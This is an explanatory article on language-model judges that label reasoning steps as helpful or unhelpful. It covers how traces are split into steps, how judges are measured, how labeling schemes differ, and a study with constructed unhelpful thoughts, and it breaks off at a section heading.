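# Language models as judges of whether a reasoning step helps

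## Reasoning traces, steps and judges

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. A judge is a language model that reads a problem and some of this working, then labels the working as helpful or unhelpful, or as right or wrong. The judge may be the model that wrote the trace or a different one. Working can fail to help because it has no substance, addresses a different question or contains an error, and a judge that detects one of these faults may well miss another.

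Developers want such labels partly for checking. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer often goes wrong at one identifiable place, and a model that is told where can try again. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a panel of models mark the faults in 1,920 traces on competition problems, then gave the marks to the model that had written the traces. On the 877 flagged traces, a second attempt succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was told only where the faults were, and 76.2% when it was also told what they were and how serious. Labels can also help shorten traces, which saves money because companies bill for them by the token (a word or a piece of one). Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, found that the models they tested reached the right answer within the first third of their steps on average. They cut token use by 20 to 50% on standard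 tests, at comparable accuracy, by stopping a model once its steps turned from building an answer to checking it. Developers can also use labels to train models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared training on labels for each step with training on labels for the outcome alone, and the step labels gave better results at every amount of data. But human experts cannot read every attempt a model makes during training, so that method needs automatic judges.

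### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes its trace in the same way, before the answer, so anything in the trace can affect the answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the simple setup that the company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A template had the model think first and then answer, with each part between its own pair of tags, and DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. As training went on, the responses grew longer and the answers improved.

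Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* shows the model Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, divides 147 by 21 and gets a remainder of 0, and then answers 21. Each division is a step. A fourth line that repeated the second division would be a redundant step, because it would be correct but add nothing. Most traces are much longer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

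Neither company shows customers the raw trace. Customers see at most a summary, which at Anthropic is written by a different model. For this reason, Belkhiter and colleagues used only open models, and most research on traces does the same. Other tests use written solutions, the step-by-step text that a model presents as its answer. The solutions in Hard2Verify, a test built on mathematical olympiads, average about 9 steps, while the raw traces in the retry experiment above average about 154.

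### Cutting a trace into steps

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "thought" to mean any chunk of a reasoning trace, up to the whole trace. A step is shorter, usually a sentence, a line or a paragraph, but there is no agreed rule for where one ends. Belkhiter and colleagues note in their survey that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose.

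Most researchers split reasoning traces into steps at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies this by citing PRM800K, a large dataset in which people labelled steps on separate lines. The method takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which three models voted on whether the reasoning changed direction at 200 blank lines from each of two datasets. They found a change at 33.5% and 28.0% of the blank lines, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of comparison points inside a step. So a step split this way usually holds a single idea, though that idea often continues over several steps.

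Where blank lines fall also depends on how a model formats its text. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that splitting at blank lines left some solutions in tiny fragments and others in long paragraphs. They removed every line break and had a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. It changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) guards against altered wording with a prompt that requires the pieces, when rejoined, to reproduce the trace character for character. Wang and colleagues did not trust models to split the text, partly because a second run may split it in different places. They kept the blank-line rule but required a sentence to end before the gap, which more often keeps a block of code or algebra in one piece. A fixed rule can come close to a model's splits. *Understanding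 Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one that looks for the words a particular model uses to begin a new step, such as "Now". It produced about 62 pieces per trace, and 91.5% of them matched GPT-5 Mini's splits.

Some papers use finer or coarser units. In *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), the unit is a sentence or clause, with a median length of 16 tokens. In *StepWiser* (2025), each chunk is meant to serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation. For the DeltaBench test, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, split traces at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering a separate subtask. Human annotators labelled these sections. The average trace had 4,418 tokens and 16 sections.

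The choice of unit affects every percentage based on it. One false claim in such a trace makes one of 16 sections wrong, about 6% of the units, but may make only one unit in a few hundred wrong if the units are sentences.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

Yang and colleagues give their judges the smallest input, a problem and a thought. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supplies the problem and a whole response but no reference answer, since one is usually unavailable in practice. A judge of single steps tends to need the context around them. The judge in *Routes of Reasoning* receives the full trace along with each segment, because the same equation can be a new result, a remembered fact or a repetition of an earlier line. Human annotators often get more help than models do. Zheng and colleagues gave theirs the reference solutions after annotators with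 doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics had hesitated over olympiad problems.

A judge may answer yes or no, or assign the step to a category. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses good, OK and bad, with OK covering steps that are correct but unnecessary, and the TRACES taxonomy has 13 types of step. Wang and colleagues' judges return a list of faults, each with step numbers, a severity and supporting evidence. In ProcessBench, the judge returns the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.

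Stopping at the first error, as ProcessBench does, avoids the difficulty of deciding whether later steps are right. If a solution finds x = 2 where it should find x = 3, the algebra after that point may be valid and still lead to a wrong answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step and counts any step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong. A judge that accepts the later algebra as correct therefore loses marks in *Hard2Verify* but not in ProcessBench.

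All of this can be done with a prompted judge, meaning a general-purpose model plus instructions. The alternative is a process reward model, which developers train on labelled steps for this one job. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, describe two designs. A discriminative model reads the problem and the solution so far and scores each step with a number. A generative model writes out its check in words and ends with a verdict, and the probability it assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the score. Either way, finding errors requires a threshold for which scores count as failures. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the location of the error. He et al. doubted that a threshold from one dataset would suit another, so they set theirs one standard deviation below the average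 score.

The source of the training labels also matters. Some labels come from people, and others come from rollouts, which are fresh continuations from a given step that show how often it leads to the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that a reward model based on rollouts measures whether a step could still lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

Judging an answer similarly differs from judging a step. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study read a whole response, but the study counts a response as correct if its final answer matches the known one, however it got there. The difference matters little on easy problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. A step can also be useless without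 being wrong, and checking the final answer doesn't reveal that.

### Measuring a judge

Two rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. The detection rate is the share of unhelpful steps it labels unhelpful. The acceptance rate is the share of helpful steps it labels helpful. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can score 100% on either by giving every step the same label. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates.

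Precision starts from the flags: of all the steps that the judge called unhelpful, it is the share that really were. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, which goes by the name of recall in this formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical set of 100 steps, 10 are unhelpful. A judge catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Its detection rate is 80%, its acceptance rate is 90% and its balanced accuracy is 85%. These figures look respectable, but only 8 of its 17 flags are right, so its precision is 47% and its F1 is 59%. Its plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

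The trouble lies in the mix of steps. A small error rate on 90 good steps yields about as many flags as a high success rate on 10 bad ones. Here is the same judge, with the same two rates, on other mixes:

| Unhelpful steps | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 89% | 84% |
| 42% | 85% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 10% | 85% | 89% | 47% | 59% |
| 3% | 85% | 90% | 20% | 32% |

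Two of these rows correspond to real data. Human experts marked 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify as wrong. The panel of Wang and colleagues flagged 8,711 of 295,453 steps in raw traces, just under 3%, though this is the panel's own count and the true share could be quite different. Claude Opus 4.6, judging alone on Hard2Verify, caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and 81.7% of its flags were right, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one sound step in ten. If it caught wrong steps and wrongly flagged sound ones at the same rates in text where 3% of steps are wrong, only about one in six of its flags would be right.

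Papers also use the name F1 for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of the detection and acceptance rates. Pandit and colleagues call it "Balanced F1", and ProcessBench calls it F1. The judge in the worked example would score 85% on Balanced F1 and 59% on ordinary F1. Balanced F1 is low when either rate is low, so a judge that accepts every step scores zero, though its balanced accuracy is 50%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct came fairly close to that pattern on Hard2Verify, with a balanced accuracy of 54.3 and a Balanced F1 of 18.4. Balanced F1 also depends on the form of the output. On the same solutions, GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it labelled each step and 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong one.

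The right measure for choosing a judge depends on how its labels will be used. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy when the labels will be used to compare how often different models misbehave. If the true share of bad items is x, a judge with detection rate d and false-flag rate f flags a share d·x + f·(1 − x) of all items, so a true difference between two models is multiplied by d − f. The judge in the worked example flags 17% of items when 10% are bad, but it preserves 70% of any difference between models, whatever the share of bad items. In one of the paper's cases, with 1,000 items and 8.3% violations, the preferred judge raised 196 flags, of which 63 were right. That may be good enough for ranking models, but using such a judge to delete steps from a trace would remove about two good steps for every bad one.

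## What makes a reasoning step unhelpful

Researchers define unhelpful reasoning steps in different ways. Some ask whether a step is true, others whether it is relevant to the problem, and others whether it brings the model closer to an answer. A step can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the rate at which a judge detects unhelpful steps means little without a definition. The definition determines which labels are correct and how much work the judge has to do to produce them.

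### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of unhelpful thoughts. An uninformative thought sounds like reasoning but contains nothing specific to the problem. An irrelevant thought addresses a completely different question. A misdirecting thought addresses a slightly altered version of the question. An incorrect thought addresses the right question but contains errors and ends in a wrong answer.

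They illustrate all four with one problem. A polynomial p has degree 5, and p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for each integer n from 2 to 7. What is p(8)?

The uninformative thought begins with a promise to work "step by step" and ends by announcing an answer, but it never mentions a polynomial or gives a number. The irrelevant thought is about photosynthesis and concludes that plants make sugar. The misdirected thought is about a polynomial of degree 3 that follows the same formula for n = 2, 3, 4 and 5, and it concludes that p(6) = 1/15. The incorrect thought restates the original problem accurately but concludes that p(8) = 1/9, when the right answer is 3/56.

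A judge can reject the misdirected thought without doing any mathematics, by carefully comparing it with the question, because it has the wrong degree and finds p(6) instead of p(8). This comparison doesn't reveal the error in the incorrect thought, which a judge can reject only by finding the line where the working fails or by solving the problem.

Solving it takes a few lines. The obvious shortcut is to put n = 8 into the formula, which gives 8/63, but the problem promises the formula only for n from 2 to 7. A safer route uses differences. Take a polynomial's values at consecutive whole numbers and subtract each value from the next, and the results follow a polynomial one degree lower. For a polynomial of degree 5, five rounds of subtraction leave a constant and a sixth leaves zero. Written out for the values from p(2) to p(8), the sixth round is

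p(8) − 6p(7) + 15p(6) − 20p(5) + 15p(4) − 6p(3) + p(2) = 0

The formula supplies p(2) = 2/3, p(3) = 3/8, p(4) = 4/15, p(5) = 5/24, p(6) = 6/35 and p(7) = 7/48. Therefore

p(8) = 6(7/48) − 15(6/35) + 20(5/24) − 15(4/15) + 6(3/8) − 2/3

= 7/8 − 18/7 + 25/6 − 4 + 9/4 − 2/3

= (147 − 432 + 700 − 672 + 378 − 112)/168

= 9/168 = 3/56

The same method settles the misdirected thought's question. For a polynomial of degree 3, the fourth round of subtraction leaves zero, so

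p(6) = 4(5/24) − 6(4/15) + 4(3/8) − 2/3 = 5/6 − 8/5 + 3/2 − 2/3 = 1/15

The misdirected thought correctly answers a different question, so a judge that checked only the arithmetic would accept it. But 1/15 conflicts with the original problem, where the formula gives p(6) = 6/35.

Yang and colleagues expect the four kinds to differ in how hard they are to detect for this reason. A reader can spot an uninformative thought without seeing the question. Spotting an irrelevant thought requires a glance at the question, and spotting a misdirected one requires a closer comparison. To spot an incorrect thought, the reader has to check the solution itself. This ranking describes typical cases, and a judge that would catch 7 × 8 = 54 at once could still miss a misdirected thought that changes one digit of a long problem.

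The kinds also overlap, as the paper acknowledges. An irrelevant thought also misdirects, but towards a much more distant question, and it leads to an incorrect answer. A misdirected thought is an incorrect thought whose mistake comes early, in the statement of the question. All four kinds are unhelpful, so the overlap does not affect a judge that answers only yes or no. It would matter if the judge had to name the kind, because "incorrect" would be a defensible label for three of the four.

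Two common faults fall outside the four kinds. One is a redundant step, which is true and relevant. The other is an error in a thought that still reaches the right answer, because a thought counts as incorrect only if its answer is wrong.

### Truth, relevance and progress

Many disagreements about labels come from running three questions together. Is the step true? Is it about the problem? Does it advance the solution? The four kinds of thought and the redundant step give different patterns of answers:

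| | Is it true? | Is it about the problem? | Does it advance the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative thought | Makes no claim to test | In tone only | No |
| Irrelevant thought | Often | No | No |
| Misdirected thought | Often, of the altered question | Nearly | Not directly |
| Incorrect thought | Not all of it | Yes | Perhaps in part |
| Redundant step | Yes | Yes | No |

The less definite entries matter because these thoughts can still be partly useful. A misdirected thought can contain a method that carries over, as the subtraction method does from degree 3 to degree 5. An incorrect thought can set up a problem correctly and make a mistake only in the last line. A judge that has to call the whole thought helpful or unhelpful can't record which parts were useful, which is one reason other researchers label single steps.

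The three questions also require different information. Judging relevance requires the problem and the step, while judging truth requires the step and whatever it relies on. Progress is harder to judge because it depends on earlier steps and often on later ones. A judge that has read only up to the current step can't yet know whether the approach will work.

Some experimental evidence supports judging whether a step is true separately from whether it makes progress. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, GPT-5 Mini labelled each step twice using separate prompts, once as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and once as correct, partially correct or hallucinated (wrong or unsupported). The researchers then trained a small network on diagrams of how the steps depended on one another, without any of the text. It recognised 66.5%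 of the redundant steps and 65.2% of the relevant ones, but only 7.9% of the hallucinated ones. This suggests that redundancy depends largely on how a step relates to its neighbours, while error depends mostly on the content of the step itself. However, the diagrams partly build in this result, because one type of link represents repetition, and 66% is a modest score when guessing would give about 50%.

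The same paper cites a 2025 survey by Jinu Lee and Julia Hockenmaier, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, which sorts the criteria in this field into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Factuality and validity roughly split the question of truth between facts and inferences, and utility corresponds to progress.

### How researchers label single steps

Before today's reasoning models, *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) already scored each step separately for correctness and for informativeness, meaning that it adds something new that helps towards the answer. One of its examples asks what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. A model's first step concluded that the Moon and Earth are both planets, which is false about the Moon and wouldn't help even if it were true. In another example, the third step was correct but got no closer to the answer than the second.

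The measure of informativeness was how much more easily a language model could predict the answer the reasoning had reached, whether or not it was correct, once the model had the step. A false step that strongly suggests a wrong answer could therefore score as informative.

Prasad and colleagues also classed word-for-word repeats, paraphrases of earlier steps and sentences unrelated to the problem as low informativeness. The graph study above separates repetition from irrelevance and found much more repetition. Fewer than 1% of the steps in its data were irrelevant. The traces came from three open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters working on science and general-knowledge questions, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that the irrelevant thoughts in Yang and colleagues' test are an artificial extreme, and that a judge of ordinary traces will see far more repeated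 steps than irrelevant ones.

Problems with pictures give a model more irrelevant details to describe. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o counts the puppies with their tongues out in two images. Two of its eight steps describe the blanket and the background, and the judge marked both as irrelevant. The judge is instructed to ignore whether a step is true and to count it as relevant if at least 75% of its content is an attempt to solve the problem, even if the attempt contains a fallacy or contradicts an earlier step. Repeats, summaries and confirmations also count as relevant.

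The same paper uses a stricter prompt for reflections, the moments when a model doubts or reconsiders something. Under that prompt, a reflection is invalid if it only repeats earlier content, reaches a wrong conclusion, or proposes a new method without carrying it out. A repeated remark can therefore be correctly labeled both relevant and an invalid reflection. Around 30 to 40% of reflections failed to help.

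Researchers who want shorter traces need a definition that penalises repetition. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) label steps as necessary, redundant or uncertain. Necessary steps include planning, calculation and any check that finds and fixes an error. Redundant steps include checks of work that is already right and second derivations of a correct answer, but also false statements that make no progress, so the label is broader than the ordinary word. Uncertain steps include correct exploration away from the main line and steps that mix necessary and redundant content.

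Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use five labels in a fixed order of priority, and the judge gives each step the first one that fits:

1. Reversion: the model needlessly doubts or abandons correct work, and the solution goes backwards.
2. Error: the step contains a mistake that the model does not explicitly correct.
3. Redundant: the step is correct but restates something already established.
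4. Mechanical: the step is correct and new but only carries out a routine operation, such as expanding brackets.
5. Useful: everything else, described as a real contribution that advances the solution.

Many steps labeled mechanical are necessary to the solution. In traces by Qwen3.5-27B, the judge labeled 63.9% of steps useful, 7.6% redundant, 1.0% reversions and 0.3% errors, which leaves about 27% as mechanical. About three quarters of the steps not labeled useful were therefore correct, non-repetitive calculation, and counting them as unhelpful would make the model's reasoning look much worse than it is.

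The label also affects the reward in training. For a trace with the right answer, Liu and colleagues multiply the share of useful steps by a factor of 1 − λr for each of the other labels, where r is the label's share of the steps and λ is its penalty. A further factor favours short traces. The penalty is 0.05 for mechanical steps and 0.40 for errors. Suppose six of ten steps are useful. Before the length factor, the reward is 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.59 if the other four are mechanical and 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.50 if they are errors. Most of the reduction comes from the smaller share of useful steps, so necessary arithmetic lowers the reward almost as much as mistakes do.

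### One trace under three schemes

An invented example shows how far these definitions diverge. Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20. What is the sum of their squares? A model writes:

1. Look for whole numbers. The pairs 1 and 20, 2 and 10, and 4 and 5 multiply to 20, but none of them adds up to 10.
2. Use the identity (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² instead.
3. So the sum of the squares is 100 − 20 = 80.
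4. Wait, the identity has 2xy, not xy. The sum is 100 − 40 = 60.
5. Check: the numbers are 5 + √5 and 5 − √5. Their squares are 30 + 10√5 and 30 − 10√5, which add up to 60.
6. The answer is 60.

The table shows the result of applying three sets of written instructions to this trace as literally as possible. Jiang and colleagues wrote the "Relevance only" rule for problems with pictures, but it works equally well here. "Three labels" is Nie and colleagues' scheme, and "Five labels" is Liu and colleagues'.

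| Step | Relevance only | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dead end | Relevant | Uncertain | Useful, by default |
| 2. Choice of identity | Relevant | Necessary | Useful |
| 3. Error, corrected later | Relevant | Redundant | Error, or useful by default |
| 4. Correction | Relevant | Necessary | Useful |
| 5. Confirming check | Relevant | Redundant | Redundant |
| 6. Final answer | Relevant | Necessary | Redundant |

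The three schemes agree only that choosing the identity and correcting the mistake are helpful. They differ even on the last line, because Nie and colleagues generally count an explicit final answer as necessary, while under the five labels it restates something already established.

Suppose a judge flags the error, the check and the final answer as unhelpful. All three flags are right under the five labels, if the error is counted as an error. Two are right under the three labels, and none are right under the relevance rule. The judge's precision is 100%, 67% or 0% for the same verdicts on the same text. Scores from papers that use different schemes therefore can't be compared directly, even when the papers use the same word for a label.

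### Checks that confirm a correct result

Confirming checks matter most in practice because models write so many of them. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in traces from four open models on competition mathematics. Steps that reflect on the reasoning often made up a third of a trace or more. In traces by Qwen3-8B, between 40 and 58% of these reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and about 85 to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it. If a third of all steps are reflections, confirming checks make up about 11 to 18% of the trace. If one scheme labels these checks redundant and another labels them relevant, the two will disagree on about one step in seven for this reason alone.

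Long and colleagues label a recheck necessary if it finds an error and unnecessary if it doesn't. The graph study takes nearly the opposite view, describing repeated steps in a trace as "good redundancy" on the grounds that they reflect checking and exploration. It classifies 6.6% of steps this way on average, and 19.2% in the longest third of traces. But it identifies these steps only by their repetition and doesn't test whether going back achieved anything. It counts another 49.0% of steps as inefficient, either because the judge found them removable or because they came in a poor order.

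A check that leaves the solution unchanged is unnecessary only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would find no mistake. Suppose a check uses 100 tokens, and one check in ten catches a mistake that would otherwise waste an attempt of 4,000 tokens. Ten checks then use 1,000 tokens and save 4,000, so checking is worthwhile even though nine of the ten only confirm what was already there.

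Long and colleagues' method reflects this difference. When a model begins a check, the method looks up similar checks from earlier traces and suppresses the new one only if those rarely found anything. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with accuracy roughly unchanged, which is good evidence that many confirming checks are unnecessary. It also suggests that a label based on outcome alone is the wrong way to decide which ones a model should skip.

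How the check is done may matter too. In the invented trace, the model reaches 60 by a different route, so an error in the identity would probably have come to light. Under Jiang and colleagues' reflection prompt, a check passes if it uses a new insight to verify a conclusion, so this one would probably pass, but rereading "100 − 40 = 60" would not. Nie and colleagues label both redundant. Under the five labels, phrasing can also matter, because the prompt lists "wait" as a sign of a reversion, and reversion has the highest priority. If step 5 began "Wait, is 60 really right?", a judge might call it a reversion, although the definition requires the reasoning to go backwards and here it doesn't.

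### Dead ends

The search for whole numbers in step 1 is correct and concerns the problem, but the final derivation doesn't use it, so a shortened solution would leave it out. But the model turns to the identity because the search fails. In some problems, elimination is the whole method. A model that rules out three of four options has answered the question, even though each of the three looked like a dead end at the time.

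Nie and colleagues labeled reasoning steps only on questions that the model under study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time. They excluded harder questions because exploration on those can look redundant and still contribute to the solution. Even on the easy questions, their three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.59 for one set of traces and 0.64 for another. The researchers then discarded every step on which the judges disagreed. This made the data cleaner, but a judge's success on the remaining, undisputed steps is weak evidence of how it would handle a real dead end.

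Long and colleagues distinguish rechecking a result from rethinking an approach, and their method leaves rethinking alone because it can rescue a solution. The five labels don't make this distinction. A correct step that leads nowhere is not a reversion, an error or a repeat. Unless the judge regards it as routine calculation, the only label left is "useful", whose description it doesn't meet either.

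### Errors that the model later corrects

Step 3 of the invented trace is false, and step 4 corrects it. A judge of factual accuracy should flag step 3 despite the correction. The graph study's prompt for factual accuracy would require this, since under it the judge must assess every step independently. A judge of the trace as a whole might reasonably overlook the mistake because it had no lasting effect.

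Liu and colleagues give two definitions of an error, which differ on whether a corrected mistake counts. Their general description counts any locally invalid step as an error, even if the final answer is right. Their scoring prompt counts only mistakes that are not explicitly corrected. Under the prompt, a corrected mistake can't be labeled redundant or mechanical either, because both labels require the step to be correct. The only label left is "useful", which they probably did not intend.

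In one real trace, a model has to find the degree of a sum of three fractions and first answers 2. It then tries specific numbers, gets the constant 1, identifies the two ideas it had confused and concludes that the degree is 0. The test is valuable only because of the earlier mistake. If the model had been right the first time, the same test would only have confirmed the answer, and most schemes would have classified it as redundant.

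A correction's label thus depends on another step, which makes it risky to delete steps one at a time. Nie and colleagues' scheme marks step 3 of the invented trace as redundant and step 4 as necessary. If step 3 is deleted, step 4 opens with an objection to something that is no longer there, but its calculation is still essential. If the trace were split more finely, the objection and the calculation would be separate steps, and only the calculation would need to stay.

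### How far people agree, and what labels leave out

Human labels offer some support for the judge's distinction between useful and unhelpful steps. Liu and colleagues had two experts with doctoral-level training mark about 1,250 steps as useful or not useful. The experts agreed with each other on 90% of them, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched their shared verdict on 88%. But the judge had already divided the traces into steps for the experts. The experts also didn't have to tell reversions, errors, redundant steps and mechanical steps apart, so the test didn't check how well the judge does that.

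Labeling the steps in a reasoning trace can't reveal that a step is missing. For *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had 21 people assess the reasoning of six models on 100 programming tasks. Missing content was the most common fault, accounting for 44.5% of the problems they found, and most of it was failure to handle unusual inputs. Every step in such a trace could be true, relevant and useful, and the program could still crash on an empty file. Jiang and colleagues address this by having people first write down the key steps that a solution needs. A judge then counts how many of them appear, but this method requires a reference solution for every problem.

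## A test with four kinds of constructed thoughts

Researchers can avoid many disputes over labels by making the faulty reasoning themselves, because they then know what is wrong with it. Yang and colleagues made thoughts of all four kinds, paired them with test questions and asked five models whether each thought helped. The larger models rejected irrelevant thoughts almost every time. All five were much worse at rejecting incorrect thoughts, although they could solve most of the questions.

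### Making the thoughts

The questions come from five public tests. AIME 24 and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks. ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond contain science questions with four answer options each. Every question has an uninformative, an irrelevant and a misdirected thought, but only 1,240 of the 2,064 also have an incorrect one. The last column shows the number of questions in a control test with correct thoughts.

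| Test | All questions | With an incorrect thought | In the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 779 | 1,160 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 188 | 165 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 99 | 160 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 146 | 485 |
| Total | 2,064 | 1,240 | 1,995 |

Yang and colleagues wrote the uninformative thoughts by hand. They collected filler phrases such as "Hmm, let me think" from traces by the R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its large model R1, and combined them into 15 short texts that resemble reasoning but have no content. In one, the writer remembers from class how to solve the question, worries about a possible special case, and settles on "this" as the answer. They used each text for about 138 questions, so the result for this kind of thought rests on only 15 texts. All 15 are under 100 words, far shorter than most real traces,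 so a model could recognize them by length alone.

The irrelevant thoughts are real traces attached to the wrong questions. The R1-Distill models solved the test questions, and the researchers randomly reassigned 1,590 of the resulting traces, drawn evenly from each model and each test. Some pairs are unrelated, such as a question about the midpoint of a line segment and a trace about writing a Python function to find a median. Others are closer, because the new question could come from the same test. For example, a question about solving √(3x − 5) = 2 for x got a trace that simplifies √242 to 11√2.

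To make the misdirected thoughts, the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini each question with its answer and had it alter the question slightly so that the answer changed. The R1-Distill models then worked on the altered questions, and their traces became the thoughts. For example, one original question was to compute (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, which is 6 + 9i. The altered version replaces 1 + 2i with 2 + 3i, and the trace correctly reaches 12 + 15i. The researchers inspected 50 altered questions and found that both the question and the answer had changed in all of them. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that would hardly affect the conclusions.

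The incorrect thoughts come from the smallest R1-Distill model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and did not serve as a judge. It attempted every question five times at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random and mistakes more likely. Yang and colleagues kept one wrong attempt per question and dropped any question the model answered correctly all five times. This left 95% of the GPQA questions but only 29% of the MATH-500 questions. The questions with an incorrect thought are therefore harder than the full set, at least for a small model.

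The researchers also shortened the irrelevant and misdirected thoughts, and mainly compared the full text with its first 10%. A 10% version often does little more than restate its question and sketch a plan. They did not shorten the incorrect thoughts because the cut might have removed the error.

### Three questions for four kinds of thought

The judges were the R1-Distill models with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters (7B to 70B). Each read a question and a thought and answered yes or no to a prompt that depended on the kind of thought. For uninformative thoughts, the judge decided whether the text held the detailed information needed to solve the question or was "just mere rambling". For irrelevant and misdirected thoughts, it decided whether the text solved the given question or a different one. For incorrect thoughts, it decided whether the text solved the question correctly.

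The correct verdict was always "no". The prompts told the judge not to solve the question itself, and the researchers supplied the opening words of its reasoning to keep it on task. A program extracted the verdicts, and a manual check of 150 outputs found no extraction errors.

Yang and colleagues chose narrow questions because they wanted labels that nobody could dispute. They argue that even people's scores would have varied widely if the question had been how helpful a thought is from 1 to 10, because people interpret helpfulness differently. This defence is reasonable, given how much the labelling schemes for single steps disagree. The drawback is that the judge is told which fault to look for, which it usually wouldn't be in practice.

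### Results by kind, length and size

Accuracy, which here is the same as the detection rate, was highest for uninformative thoughts, followed by irrelevant, misdirected and incorrect ones, the order Yang and colleagues had predicted. The judges did better on the 10% versions than on the full ones. For most kinds of thought, accuracy also rose with the size of the judge. The 7B judge was the weakest, and a large share of its errors came from solving the question instead of judging the thought.

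The paper plots these accuracies as bars without values, so readers can only estimate the size of each gap. Each bar is an average over the five tests. If each test counts equally, as it does in the paper's analysis of confidence, one AIME question moves the average for incorrect thoughts by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for one ARC question. DeepSeek built the 8B and 70B models on Llama and the other three on Qwen, so a difference between two judges may reflect their starting models as well as their size.

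A full irrelevant thought is harder to reject than its first tenth, possibly because the opening of a thought mostly restates its question, so the mismatch takes up much of the short version. In the full version, the same mismatch is followed by pages of competent work and a confident answer.

The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the advantage. The judge had to say whether the thought had solved the given question, and a trace cut off at 10% usually hasn't. "No" would be a fair answer even for the first tenth of a perfect solution. Yang and colleagues didn't test shortened correct thoughts, so their data can't show how much of the advantage comes from the wording.

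They measured how sure each judge was by taking the probability it assigned to "no" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no". The table gives the percentage of verdicts for which this share was either below 5% or at least 95%.

| Kind of thought | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevant, first 10% | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
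| Irrelevant, full | 84 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Misdirected, first 10% | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misdirected, full | 91 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Incorrect | 69 | 91 | 93 | 90 | 92 |

The average probability of "no" was close to the accuracy for each kind of thought, so when the larger judges accepted an incorrect thought, they usually gave "no" a probability near zero. This limits what a developer could gain by moving the threshold, for instance by rejecting a thought whenever "no" gets more than 20%. Moving the threshold within the range from 5% to 95% could change at most 8% of the 70B judge's verdicts on incorrect thoughts and 31% of the 7B judge's, because in the rest the probability of "no" was below 5% or above 95%.

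The near-certainty may be a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty, though, because the reasoning it writes before the word "no" has probably already determined the answer. Running the same judge several times on the same thought would be a better measure.

### Judging compared with solving

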